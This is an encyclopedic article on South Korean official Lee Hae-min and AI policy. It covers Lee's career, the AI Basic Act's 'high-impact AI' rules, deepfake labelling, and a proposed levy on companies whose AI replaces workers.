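# Lee Hae-min on AI legislation and AI risk

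## Lee Hae-min's career and powers over AI policy

Lee Hae-min (이해민, born in 1973) is a South Korean official who advises President Lee Jae-myung on artificial intelligence and other new technology. A former Google product manager, Lee entered the National Assembly, the country's 300-seat parliament, in 2024. There Lee worked on the AI Basic Act, a general law in force since January 2026, and the AI Data Centre Act, which takes effect in March 2027. Lee has been Senior Presidential Secretary for AI and Future Planning (Senior Secretary for AI) since 1 September 2026.

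Many pages still describe Lee as a sitting lawmaker, and sources give two dates for Lee's move to the presidential office (Cheong Wa Dae, or the Blue House). The office announced Lee's nomination as AI chief on 30 August, as *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief* (Financial News, 2026) reported the same day. The appointment followed on 1 September, according to *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026).

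### From Google to the National Assembly

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in computer engineering at Sogang University in Seoul, then worked as a researcher at the Korea Education and Research Information Service, a state body for digital education. In 2007 Lee joined Google Korea. Lee worked there as a product manager rather than an engineer (김, 2026, *청와대 AI 정책 맡는 이해민은 누구…구글 거쳐 국회서 AI 입법 주도*). A product manager decides what a product should do and gets it to launch.

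The products included the Knowledge Graph, the store of facts about people, places and things that Google shows beside its search results. Lee also worked on Korean speech recognition, adapted search for mobile phones, and helped launch Android in South Korea. Lee worked on Google Search at the company's US headquarters, as a senior product manager from 2018. 김 lists no post in AI safety research or regulation from those years, so Lee's record on AI risk begins in the Assembly.

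Lee left Google in 2022 to become chief product officer of Opensurvey, a Korean data company. In 2024 the Rebuilding Korea Party, newly founded by former justice minister Cho Kuk, presented Lee as its second outside recruit and placed Lee third on its list for the April election. South Koreans vote once for a local candidate and once for a party, and the party vote fills 46 of the 300 seats from ranked lists. The new party won twelve of those seats, including one for Lee. Lee campaigned on supporting science and the IT industry, opening up public data and helping young scientists, and turned to AI legislation later.

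### What a small party's lawmaker can do

With twelve seats, Cho's party has little control over the Assembly's timetable. In 2024, a party needed twenty seats to form a negotiating group, which lets its floor leader bargain over the agenda and committee posts. The Democratic Party, which now governs, and the allies on its joint list won 175 seats that year, enough to pass an ordinary law without Cho's party. But they needed outside votes to reach 180, the three-fifths majority required to end a filibuster or put a bill on the fast track.

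That arithmetic explains a complaint Cho made in June 2026, after losing a by-election. The Democratic Party had refused to agree on joint candidates and had ruled out a merger, and Cho asked whether it wanted the smaller party only to make up the numbers in committee and plenary votes, as 이 reported in *조국 "단일화 거부한 민주당, 조국혁신당은 표결 숫자 채우기용인가"* (2026). Cho had reason to be bitter, but the description fits, because his party's votes mattered mostly for other people's bills.

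A single member has other powers that depend less on party size. Any lawmaker can draft a bill and look for co-sponsors. Lawmakers also sit on standing committees, which do the detailed work on bills, and can demand documents from the ministries their committee oversees. Each autumn, the committees audit the government in weeks of public hearings, where members question ministers and agency heads.

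Lee sat on the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, which handles most AI bills. 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다 [정종오의 질문과답]*, recalls that Lee kept asking about policy during the October 2025 audit, while a row over the wedding of the committee chair's daughter repeatedly disrupted the hearings. Lee asked about the science minister's promotion to deputy prime minister and how the upcoming spending on the government's AI programme would be monitored. Lee also asked about a contract between the state nuclear company and the American firm Westinghouse, and about the previous government's cuts to research funding. 정 is a columnist who plainly admired Lee's performance, but the topics themselves show that Lee used the committee seat for budgets and contracts as much as for AI.

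By August 2026 Lee had moved to the National Policy Committee, which oversees financial regulation, competition policy and personal data protection. The move probably came at the end of May 2026, because the Assembly reassigns committee seats halfway through its four-year term. It took Lee off the committee that revises most AI bills.

Lee's positions in the party carried no legislative power. As chair of the Rebuilding Korea Party's special committee on AI, Lee led the party's work on AI policy and held a forum at the Assembly on open AI systems in April 2026. Lee was also the party's secretary-general, its chief administrator, by the time Cho resigned as leader on 4 June 2026. Lee announced on Facebook that the party's leadership had met to deal with the resignation, according to 이데일리's *조국 사퇴한 혁신당, 신장식 권한대행 체제 돌입* (2026).

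### How a bill becomes law, and what its sponsor can claim

A South Korean bill comes either from the government or from a group of at least ten lawmakers. One of them normally acts as lead sponsor, and newspapers call it that person's bill. The Speaker sends the bill to the standing committee that covers its subject. The committee's members hear the sponsor explain the bill and the committee's expert staff report on it. For an entirely new law, they usually hold a public hearing too. A subcommittee goes through the text in detail, and most of the rewriting happens at this stage, often out of public view.

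Once the full committee has approved a bill, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks its wording and its fit with existing law. The bill then goes to a plenary vote, in which more than half of all members must take part and more than half of those present must vote in favour. The president has fifteen days to promulgate the law or return it. The Assembly can pass a returned bill over the president's objection with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A bill that never leaves its committee lapses when the Assembly's term ends, which for the present Assembly is in May 2028.

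Popular subjects attract many bills at once, and AI has been very popular. When a committee has many overlapping bills, it seldom chooses one of them. It usually writes its own bill, called the committee alternative, using whatever it likes from the others, and submits it in the chair's name. The original bills never reach a plenary vote, and the Assembly records each as 대안반영폐기, which means roughly "discarded, reflected in the alternative."

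When a profile credits Lee with a bill that the final law "reflected", the word refers to this filing category, which does not measure how much of the bill survived. The category includes bills that supplied most of the final articles and bills that supplied a single definition. A bill can be included even if a clause in the law contradicts what it originally proposed.

Lee filed the data centre bill as lead sponsor in January 2026, 김 reports, and the Assembly combined it with other members' bills on the subject into an alternative bill. The plenary passed the alternative in May and the government promulgated it in June. The title changed from a special act to promote AI data centres to one to promote the AI data centre *industry*. Identifying which provisions are Lee's requires comparing the two texts.

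Lee posted a statement on Facebook on the day of the nomination, and reports quote it differently. In 정's version, Lee had got the AI Basic Act, the AI Data Centre Act and other bills passed. 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, quotes Lee as having "pursued" such legislation. "Pursued" is the safer verb, because a lead sponsor from a party of twelve can introduce a bill and argue for it in committee, but others decide its final contents.

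### The appointment and the Assembly seat

The post Lee took had been empty for months. Its first holder, Ha Jung-woo, who had come from the cloud business of the internet company Naver, left in the spring of 2026 to run in a by-election. So did Im Mun-yeong, the vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that draws up the country's medium- and long-term plans for AI. Lee does not seem to have been the first choice to succeed Ha. In June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* reported that Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran Amazon Web Services' work with start-ups in South Korea, had been chosen. On 30 August the presidential office named Lee Hae-min instead, and the same day it brought Ha back, this time as vice-chair of the Strategy Committee.

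Lee had to give up the Assembly seat because nobody may be a lawmaker and a senior presidential secretary at once, as 김 explained in *이해민 신임 AI수석 내정자 "전 국민 체감하는 정책 성과 낼 것"* (2026). The law lets lawmakers keep their seats when they become ministers, but those elected from party lists have by custom resigned anyway, since the next person on the list can take over.

Yong Hye-in, the Basic Income Party's only lawmaker and the president's nominee for gender equality minister, broke with that custom the next day by announcing a decision to stay in the Assembly. Yong had won the seat on the Democratic Party's joint list, so resigning would have given it to a Democrat and left the Basic Income Party with no seats, according to 라 (2026), in *'비례 사퇴' 관행 깬 용혜인 "양해 구한다"*.

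Lee's seat stays with the Rebuilding Korea Party, because when a list seat falls vacant, the election commission gives it to the next candidate on the list of the party that won it. The successor's term begins as soon as the commission decides. *민주당 비례대표 승계 하정애 충북도의원 임기 시작* (이, 2026) describes this procedure in a provincial council, and the same election law governs the National Assembly. The party has no such guarantee for Lee's committee place or unfinished bills. Sixteen days before the nomination, Lee filed a bill on AI and employment jointly with the Democratic lawmaker Lee Ju-hee, and it must now proceed without one of its two lead sponsors.

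### What the Senior Secretary can and cannot do

In the Assembly, Lee could propose laws, vote on them and make ministers answer in public, but could not tell any ministry what to do first. As a senior secretary, Lee cannot file bills or vote on them, and cannot issue regulations because that power belongs to the president, the prime minister and the ministers. Lee's influence now comes from advising the president and deciding, in the president's name, which ministry's plans take priority. Much of this happens in private, so Lee's part in a decision is harder to trace than it was in the Assembly.

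장 describes how the government plans to divide the work. Lee coordinates between ministries. Ha's committee brings in companies and researchers and turns their advice into long-term strategy. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister who used to head LG's AI research institute, runs the programmes: the country's own AI models, the purchase of specialised chips, the national AI computing centre and the research budget. While the other two posts were vacant, Bae's ministry also did much of the coordinating.

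Services such as the government's planned AI assistant for citizens need a coordinator. The science ministry can supply the model and the computing power, but the public services the assistant would connect to belong to the interior ministry and others.

Lee's main formal instrument for this is the CAIO council, a meeting of the chief AI officers of ministries and agencies, which Lee chairs and leads jointly with Ha. *이해민 AI수석, 부처 간 소통 시동…업계 "정책·현장 연결 기대"* (김, 2026) reports that the council had not met for about nine months when Lee first chaired it on 2 October 2026. Starting with that meeting, it expanded from 28 bodies, mostly of ministerial rank, to 42, including the Ministry of Government Legislation, which vets draft laws. Lee told the officers that good policies get stuck or slow down between ministries and promised to use the council to settle disputes instead of listening to reports.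 It is uncertain whether the council can do so, because its members answer to their own ministers and the chair's influence depends on how firmly the president supports it.

Three offices involved in AI policy can also interfere with each other's work. People in the industry told 장 that several bodies might review the same project, adding stages before a decision. The risk is greater if the Strategy Committee examines the details of individual projects, or if the presidential office starts running programmes that belong to the science ministry. Lee also comes from outside the governing party and has to win the cooperation of ministers from within it. In the Facebook statement, Lee offered to act as a bridge after months of division among the liberal parties.

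The job also extends beyond AI. The office has separate secretaries for AI policy, science and technology research, population policy, and climate, environment and energy, and 정 warns that the other three areas could end up subordinate to AI policy. The presidential office has reduced the workload somewhat by adding an adviser for very large projects, Lee Won-ju, an energy official.

Some who welcomed the appointment worried about what the Assembly would lose. An industry figure whom 장 does not name said that one of the few members with a real grasp of the technology was leaving while the AI Basic Act still needed follow-up legislation and rules for particular industries needed revising. Lee answered that AI policy had moved from declarations to execution. The worry is reasonable, although some of the loss came earlier, when Lee left the Science and ICT committee. Lee also keeps some influence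 over new laws, because the government can submit its own bills and a framework for AI legislation was on the agenda when Lee first chaired the CAIO council.

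## High-impact AI and the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act supports South Korea's AI industry and places duties on businesses that supply AI. Many of those duties concern high-impact AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields the law lists. The Act merged 19 bills, including Lee's. Press coverage credits Lee with the term "high-impact AI", which Lee defended as a way to protect people who are affected by AI but never use it.

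### Lee's bill among the nineteen

Lee filed the Bill on AI Industry Promotion and AI Use in the week of 11 November 2024, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024). Sixteen lawmakers signed it, so at least four came from outside Lee's twelve-member party. Shin & Kim say the bill, like two Democratic bills from the same week, was meant to make the country competitive in AI and give industrial promotion a legal basis.

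The Science and ICT committee, on which Lee sat, unanimously approved its own merged text on 26 November, according to another law firm, Yulchon. Lee's bill was then at most 15 days old. Much of the Act's content was older, so it cannot have originated in that bill. On 31 October the lawyers' association Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two digital rights groups had published a comparison of the first eleven bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). Eight of the eleven already gave businesses nearly the same duties that the Act now attaches to high-impact AI, and most shared a similar list of fields.

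The enforcement powers probably did not come from it either. The civil society groups complained that the eleven bills had no penalties for businesses that neglected these duties. The merged text let the science ministry investigate and issue orders, with fines for ignoring them. Park Jun-tae of the conservative People Power Party objected that the investigation clause had not been in the original bills, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

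Lee's influence is easier to see in whom the law protects. Of the eleven bills, only Hwang Hee's gave individuals rights against high-risk AI. They could demand an explanation, object or refuse. But the bill gave these rights to "users", which left unclear whether someone assessed by a welfare agency's software would qualify. The Act defines affected persons separately from users and provides that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, where technically and reasonably possible. It does not include Hwang's rights to object and refuse.

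Lee argued publicly for protecting affected people, but so did the four groups, who had called the neglect of these people one of the bills' biggest problems. It is unclear whose draft the definition came from.

### Where the term came from

On 28 November 2024, two days after the committee vote, Lee answered reporters' questions about the bill for more than two hours. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* credits Lee with the term "high-impact AI", and Lee answered a question about the reason for choosing it.

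The other bills are consistent with that. Nine of the first eleven referred to AI in "high-risk areas" and two to "high-risk AI". "High-impact" must therefore have entered the process between 31 October and 26 November, either in one of the eight later bills, which include Lee's, or during the committee's own drafting. The dates fit the other seven sponsors equally well, so crediting Lee with the term depends mainly on the newspaper's account. The term was also used abroad, in Canada's proposed AI law of 2022, which would have regulated "high-impact systems".

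Lee said the two terms covered much the same industries but differed in philosophy. In this view, a law about risk tends to put obligations on those who make or directly use a service, and can miss the people the service affects. Lee called "high-impact" the more developed idea.

The change of word has less effect than Lee suggested. The Act's definition still covers systems that may "pose risks", in the translation by DataGuidance, a legal information service. And how well a law protects affected people depends on the rights it gives them, whatever it calls the category. The EU's AI Act, which kept the term "high-risk", gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation and lets people complain to a regulator about breaches.

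### Which systems count and what follows

To count as high-impact, a system must be capable of seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights, and it must operate in one of the listed fields. These are energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions about public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add fields by decree.

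The first test addresses an objection that the four groups had raised to the phrase "high-risk areas", which was that not everything in a sensitive field is dangerous. For example, software that books hospital appointments is used in healthcare but would rarely put a patient's life or rights at risk.

Before offering a product, a business must check for itself whether the AI is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, advises companies to look closely wherever AI makes or strongly influences a decision about a person, as in insurance or recruitment.

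"AI business" covers both developers and companies that build products on a developer's AI. A shop that connects a purchased language model to its customer chatbot is an AI business, but a company does not become one just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

The table follows Shin & Kim's summary of the Act as passed.

| Duty | Who must do it | What can follow a breach |
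|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | Businesses offering the product | A fine |
| Label AI-generated output | Generative AI businesses, and any AI business supplying deepfakes | Investigation and an order; a fine for ignoring the order |
| Assess and reduce risks in very large AI systems, and report the results | Businesses responsible for systems above a set size | The same |
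| Manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | High-impact AI businesses | The same |
| Check whether a system is high-impact | All AI businesses | No fine for this duty alone |
| Try to have effects on basic rights assessed | Businesses offering products that use high-impact AI | No fine |
| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Large foreign AI businesses | A fine |

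The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company can be fined immediately for failing to tell customers they are dealing with AI, but it can be fined for running a hiring system without human oversight only if the ministry finds out, orders it to change and the company does not comply. The maximum fine is trivial for a large company, so the stronger sanction is the order, which can require the company to stop the violation.

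It is less clear who owes these duties when an organisation uses AI on other people. The four groups gave the example of a hospital that diagnoses patients with a bought-in system. If the hospital is an AI business, it has duties towards those patients. If it is the developer's "user", it has none under the Act, and the rules on protecting users protect the hospital. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies that usually opposes these groups, agreed that the Act blurs the line between the organisation using AI and the person it is used on. It asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of companies that deploy AI, and to reserve "user" for the person who finally receives the service.

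### The celebrity's voice

At the November session, Lee's example of an affected person was a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model. If the celebrity is a singer, the company that trains the model on the singer's recordings is the developer. A second company that builds an app on the model is the service provider, and both companies are AI businesses under the Act. The user is a customer who types in a sentence and hears it in the singer's voice, and the singer has no contract with the user or either company.

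The singer could plausibly qualify as an affected person. The Act requires a serious effect on life, safety or basic rights, and Korean courts have treated control over one's own voice as part of the constitutional protection of personality. But that status would help the singer little. The Act sets no procedure for claiming the right to an explanation and no fine for refusing one. The right covers how the AI reached a result. It does not clearly require the developer to reveal whose recordings it used, and it does not let the singer withhold them.

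The high-impact rules would not help either, because an entertainment app falls outside the listed fields. Lee's example is therefore a poor illustration of high-impact AI, though it shows well what an affected person is. The rules on generative AI do apply, so the app must tell customers that the voice is artificial, which protects listeners from being fooled. If the label is missing, the singer can complain to the ministry, which can investigate and order the company to add it. Any later fine goes to the state. The Act does not require the singer's consent, deletion of the recordings from the training data or compensation for the singer.

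A late proposal might have helped the singer discover the use. When the Legislation and Judiciary Committee examined the bill on 17 December 2024, the culture ministry's copyright director asked for a clause requiring generative AI companies to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, a Democratic member, called the idea unacceptable and said the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the government had settled the matter that morning, and the clause was not added.

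The singer would do better under the unfair competition law. Since 2022 it has let well-known people seek injunctions and damages when a business exploits their voice without permission in breach of fair commercial practice. An unknown voice actor would need another legal basis. A bill that Cha Ji-ho and other Democrats filed in September 2026 would give people the right to demand an explanation or review of an AI judgment, as 김 reported. It would mostly help people whom an AI system had assessed, such as benefit claimants, whereas the voice model is not used to assess the singer.

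### Traffic rules and banned AI

Lee thought South Korea was about three years behind and wanted its law to fall between the European and American models. Lee argued that Europe had begun with regulation and now worried about its lack of large technology companies, while the United States had begun with promotion and later added rules for ethical reasons. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025) similarly reads the Act as a mixture of both approaches that leans towards promotion.

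Lee had placed South Korea between the United States and the EU, both of which have since changed their policies. President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety in January 2025. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, as the lawyer 이 notes. South Korea's duties for the same kinds of system took effect in January 2026, so it is formally ahead of Europe on this point, although it is not yet collecting fines.

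Lee also said that the main purpose of regulation should be promotion, and compared the Act to the traffic lights and other rules under which the car industry grew. The comparison is fair in that companies may invest more readily when they know what the law expects. But that depends on clear rules, and six months after the Act took effect, industry was still raising problems with the criteria for high-impact AI, 이데일리 reported in July 2026. Traffic law also contains outright prohibitions, which Lee did not want in the Act.

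The EU bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while South Korea's Act bans none. When reporters raised civil society's objection to the lack of bans, Lee replied that regulation must be practical and that "you cannot regulate imagination". According to Lee, a basic law should provide a flexible framework, and laws for particular fields could follow.

The four groups had given examples of real practices. The EU's prohibitions cover social scoring, which parts of China had introduced, some forms of predictive policing, and face-recognition databases built from pictures on the internet, which the American company Clearview AI was already selling access to. The groups also argued that a later ban would be harder to pass because companies that had already built the systems would resist it, and that letting firms develop something the state might then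 outlaw was bad for industry too. This is a strong reply to Lee because even someone who wants to promote the industry has reason to accept it.

Kwon Chil-seung's bill contained a ban on some AI systems, but the committee chose not to keep it. The bill left the list of banned systems to a government decree but put broad exceptions in the law itself. The groups welcomed the ban and criticised that arrangement. Lee's preference for flexibility is a better reason to let the government add to a list than to have no list. The Act already lets the government add to its list of high-impact AI, and Lee praised it for leaving room for things nobody could yet imagine.

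The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, raised a different objection. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, its analysts Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) praised the Act's support for data, skills and industrial clusters, but criticised the size threshold for large models, the labelling rules and the process for designating high-impact AI. They argued that these provisions make companies file reports and other paperwork without making them answerable for harm.

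The singer's case supports part of that criticism, since two companies could follow every applicable rule and still owe the singer nothing under the Act. But the paperwork can still be useful, because investigators need records to establish what went wrong if a diagnostic system injures a patient. The four groups wanted more detailed records for that reason. They also found the duties in the early bills too vague to be effective, but they wanted to make them specific and attach penalties, while ITIF wanted the Assembly to restructure the law. Lee's defence of a flexible framework does not settle that disagreement, because it leaves open what a company must do for someone its AI has harmed.

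### From the vote to the grace period

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law. Kim Yong-min, a Democratic member, criticised the exemption for AI used in defence and national security, whose scope the bill left to a presidential decree. Kim pointed out that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during the crisis and asked whether the exemption could cover such uses. Yoo answered that separate legislation could deal with defence. Lee had made the same argument about banned AI, and both answers left the problem to a future law.

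The plenary passed the bill on 26 December by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

Companies spent much of that year trying to soften the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that at a hearing of Lee's committee on 25 February 2025, industry representatives asked for a grace period of two to three years. They objected to the high-impact rules, the labels and the ministry's power to investigate. In April the Democratic lawmaker Hwang Jung-a, who had also sponsored one of the 19 bills, proposed postponing the regulatory articles for three years, but they took effect on schedule.

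The government preferred to keep the duties and delay the penalties. That April it said it might create exceptions to the investigation power by decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. Start-ups feared that a single investigation could ruin them. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* that in June the science ministry told the new president's planning team it might suspend fines for some time, which would have much the same effect as delaying the clause.

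The ministry unveiled a draft enforcement decree in September 2025. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min wrote that many observers abroad had expected something closer to the EU's approach. A 40-day public consultation on the decree ran until 22 December. When the Act took effect the following month, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Companies must still meet the Act's duties during this period, but one that breaks them is unlikely to face more than an order to comply. Lee's position on the postponement and the grace period is undocumented.

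The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, and the remaining changes came into force on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when making purchases. The amendments also protect "AI-vulnerable groups", whom Shin & Kim describe as people who have difficulty using AI. The draft decree added jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region to these groups. The protection for these groups helps people who lack access to AI, whereas Lee's affected person may need protection from it.

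Lawmakers filed nine further amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Jeon Jong-deok's bill would extend the high-impact category to AI that strongly influences how employers assign work and manage staff, which would cover many people who are affected by a system they never chose to use. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety as "high-risk". That term, which "high-impact" had replaced, would return to describe the dangers of a model itself.

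The specific laws that Lee expected to follow the Act now need coordinating. On 6 November 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised ministries a common direction, centred on the AI Basic Act, for writing or revising their own laws (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). Ha said this would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

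## Deepfakes, job losses and risks from advanced AI

Lee Hae-min's most detailed proposal on harm from AI is a bill on job losses, filed with the Democratic lawmaker Lee Ju-hee in August 2026. It would charge companies whose AI replaces workers and spend the money on retraining. A colleague in Lee Hae-min's party led the best-known set of bills on deepfakes. The science minister and the vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee have spoken for the government on the dangers of the most advanced models.

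### Deepfakes and user protection

A deepfake is an image, recording or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. In South Korea the debate has centred on sexual images, especially since August 2024, when reports that teenagers were making deepfakes of classmates and teachers caused an outcry. On 28 August the science ministry said it would respond to deepfakes by adding a requirement to label AI-generated content to the AI Basic Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. A week later Lee's committee held a forum on the subject. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, cited a survey in which Koreans made up about 53% of the world's victims of deepfake pornography, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Unite After a Long Time*.

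On 9 September Park Eun-jung, a member of Lee's party, announced six bills against sexual deepfakes. Park named them after Seo Ji-hyun, who had led a justice ministry task force on digital sex crime and resigned in 2022 when the minister disbanded it. The bills contained most of what Seo had proposed in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Emphasizing 'Han Dong-hoon Responsibility Theory' Over Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. Park led the bills, though Lee may have co-signed them, because a bill needs ten lawmakers to sign it and the party had twelve. Later that month the Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

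Lee led a bill against dark patterns, filed in May 2026, according to ZDNet Korea. Dark patterns are screen designs that push people into choices they did not mean to make, such as making a subscription take one click to start and ten to cancel. The e-commerce law has banned several kinds since February 2025. Dark patterns are older than generative AI, so the bill shows Lee's interest in protecting consumers more than a view on deepfakes.

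Lee's idea of the affected person is more relevant. When a pupil uses an app to put a classmate's face on a sexual image, the classmate is affected without having used the app. The AI Basic Act requires the app's supplier to label the image as artificial, but the label does little for the classmate, who suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. The classmate needs the image taken down and the pupil stopped, which other laws have to do. Labels are more useful when the harm comes from people believing the fake, as with a video of a celebrity recommending an investment.

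Even when content is labelled, users can delete the label without penalty, and the Act's labelling duty does not cover platforms such as YouTube, Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told DigitalToday. Lee Seong-yeob suggested adding "distributors" to the law. In July 2026 the media regulator told President Lee Jae-myung that a bill on distributors who damage or delete labels was before the Assembly. The president replied that the regulator should set a clear direction itself instead of watching what the Assembly did, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports*.

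Two other bills from that July would change the labels. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party wants developers to add a mark that software can read and service providers to add one that people can see. A hidden mark could let a platform recognise a fake after someone has cropped out the visible label, though the platform would still need a reason to check for it. The Democrat Kim Woo-young would exempt simple editing, including colour correction and AI-generated backgrounds, 안 reported. Colour correction is fairly harmless, but a new background can make it look as if a politician attended a rally when they did not.

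### How the AI transition levy would work

Lee and Lee Ju-hee filed three bills on 14 August 2026 as joint lead sponsors. The main one is the Basic Society Bill for Responding to the AI Transition. Newspapers call it the "AI Basic Society Act", a name Kim also uses for Cha Ji-ho's September bill on AI in public services. The other two amend the National Finance Act and the framework law on charges. South Korea allows a new state fund or charge only if those laws list the Act that creates it, so the levy cannot work without these amendments.

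The main bill would have the government write a national strategy for the AI transition and a new plan every five years. It would give people legal rights to retraining, help finding another job and a minimum standard of living, and let the state designate hard-hit regions for extra support. Employers would have to plan how to retrain or move staff, and to warn and consult workers before any change in employment above a size set by presidential decree. Companies that met these duties could receive tax relief, 이나연 of ZDNet Korea reported.

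The levy would apply to businesses whose adoption of AI or automation has a "substantial" effect on replacing workers or their tasks. Using AI would not be enough to trigger it, and a company could owe it for replacing people with robots that don't use AI. The company that adopts the technology would pay, whereas the AI Basic Act puts most duties on the supplier. A firm that sold call-answering software to fifty banks would apparently owe nothing for the jobs the banks cut.

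The levy could be reduced or cancelled for companies that keep their staff, create jobs or prove they cannot afford it. The proceeds would go into a new fund for retraining affected workers and getting them back into work, according to 김. Press accounts give no rate and do not identify who would set it. The framework law on charges requires the Act that establishes a charge to state the rate and the method of calculation clearly. A decree can fill in details only within limits set by the Act.

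### An insurer replaces its phone agents

Suppose an insurer with 2,000 employees, 400 of them phone agents, brings in an AI system to answer routine calls. Eighteen months later it has 280 agents, having dismissed 50, moved 30 to other departments and not replaced 40 who left. These figures, and the levy rate and training cost used below, are invented.

The insurer would first need a retraining plan and, if the cuts exceeded the decree's threshold, would have to give advance notice and hold consultations. Labour law already requires 50 days' notice and talks with workers' representatives before redundancies. The bill would add most to these protections when an employer shrinks its workforce without dismissing anyone, provided the decree counts unfilled vacancies as a change in employment.

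The amount the insurer would owe depends on both the rate and the definition of replacement. At 3 million won for each job replaced, it would owe 360 million won (about $240,000) if all 120 positions counted, 270 million if transferred staff did not count, and 150 million if only dismissals counted.

The exemption could matter even more. If the insurer hired 100 salespeople and programmers over the same period, its total workforce would have grown by ten. It could then ask for relief for having created jobs, although the 50 dismissed agents would be no better off. To prevent this, the rules would have to count jobs in the affected occupation instead of across the whole payroll.

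A dismissed agent could still ask for help, because the bill gives the right to retraining to people in general, not just to former employees of companies that paid. The money would probably reach the agent through existing public job centres and training subsidies. If a course cost 5 million won, a levy of 150 million won would train 30 of the 50 dismissed agents, and the fund would need money from other companies or the state budget to train the other 20.

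### Proving that AI took the job

The insurer is an easy case, since its records would show the software taking over calls as the number of agents fell. In most workplaces, though, AI takes over parts of many jobs. About seven in ten South Korean companies have seen it replace roughly 10% of their tasks, according to Cho (2026), in *S. Korea*. In a team of ten, that equals one person's work, but nobody's whole job has gone. The employer may leave a post empty the next time someone quits, perhaps in a year when sales are also falling.

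The state could ask employers why they are laying people off, as New York State has done on its layoff notices since March 2025. But if citing AI triggers a levy, employers have a strong incentive to blame the economy. Officials could instead compare the company with similar ones that had not adopted AI, though these are already becoming hard to find if Cho's figure is right.

A formula would remove the need to show that AI caused job losses. For example, the levy could apply whenever a company's workforce shrinks while its sales hold steady. That is simple to check, but it would charge companies that had only reorganised and miss those that replaced workers with AI during a slump. The formula could also raise constitutional problems. The Constitutional Court expects those who pay a special charge to have a particular connection to its purpose, and in 2003 it struck down a charge on cinema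 and museum tickets that funded the arts. A levy that applied whether or not AI had replaced workers would be harder to defend there.

Outsourcing makes the problem worse. Many South Korean financial companies hire contractors to run their call centres. If the insurer did this, its AI would remove jobs at the contractor without changing the insurer's own payroll. The bill's wording may be broad enough to cover the insurer, but only if officials look beyond the insurer's own staff.

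### Is a levy the right answer?

Critics often object that such charges discourage companies from adopting technology that makes them more productive. Lee answers that productivity gains will not last unless people keep their jobs and can afford to buy things. This argument has some merit, because the insurer keeps all the savings from replacing its agents and loses almost none of its customers, so it has no reason to consider what happens if every company does the same. But the argument is weaker for exporters such as chipmakers, whose customers are mostly abroad.

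The state itself could also pay for retraining. In February 2026 Choi Eun-seok and ten other People Power Party lawmakers proposed that the national AI strategy cover job security and help workers move to new roles. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the bill followed public alarm about Hyundai's Atlas humanoid robot. The bill makes the government responsible for displaced workers and creates no charge, so nobody has to prove what caused a particular job loss, but it also raises no money.

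South Korean employers already pay a contribution for job security and training, at between 0.25% and 0.85% of payroll depending on their size. Raising it would be easier than collecting a new levy, but a company that replaces people with software has a smaller payroll, so it pays less towards retraining them. If the insurer's agents earned 36 million won a year, losing 90 of them would cut its contributions by about 28 million won a year at the top rate. The best argument for Lee's levy is that it would charge companies more just as their existing contributions fall. A contribution based on profits or turnover would do much the same without requiring anyone to trace each lost job to AI.

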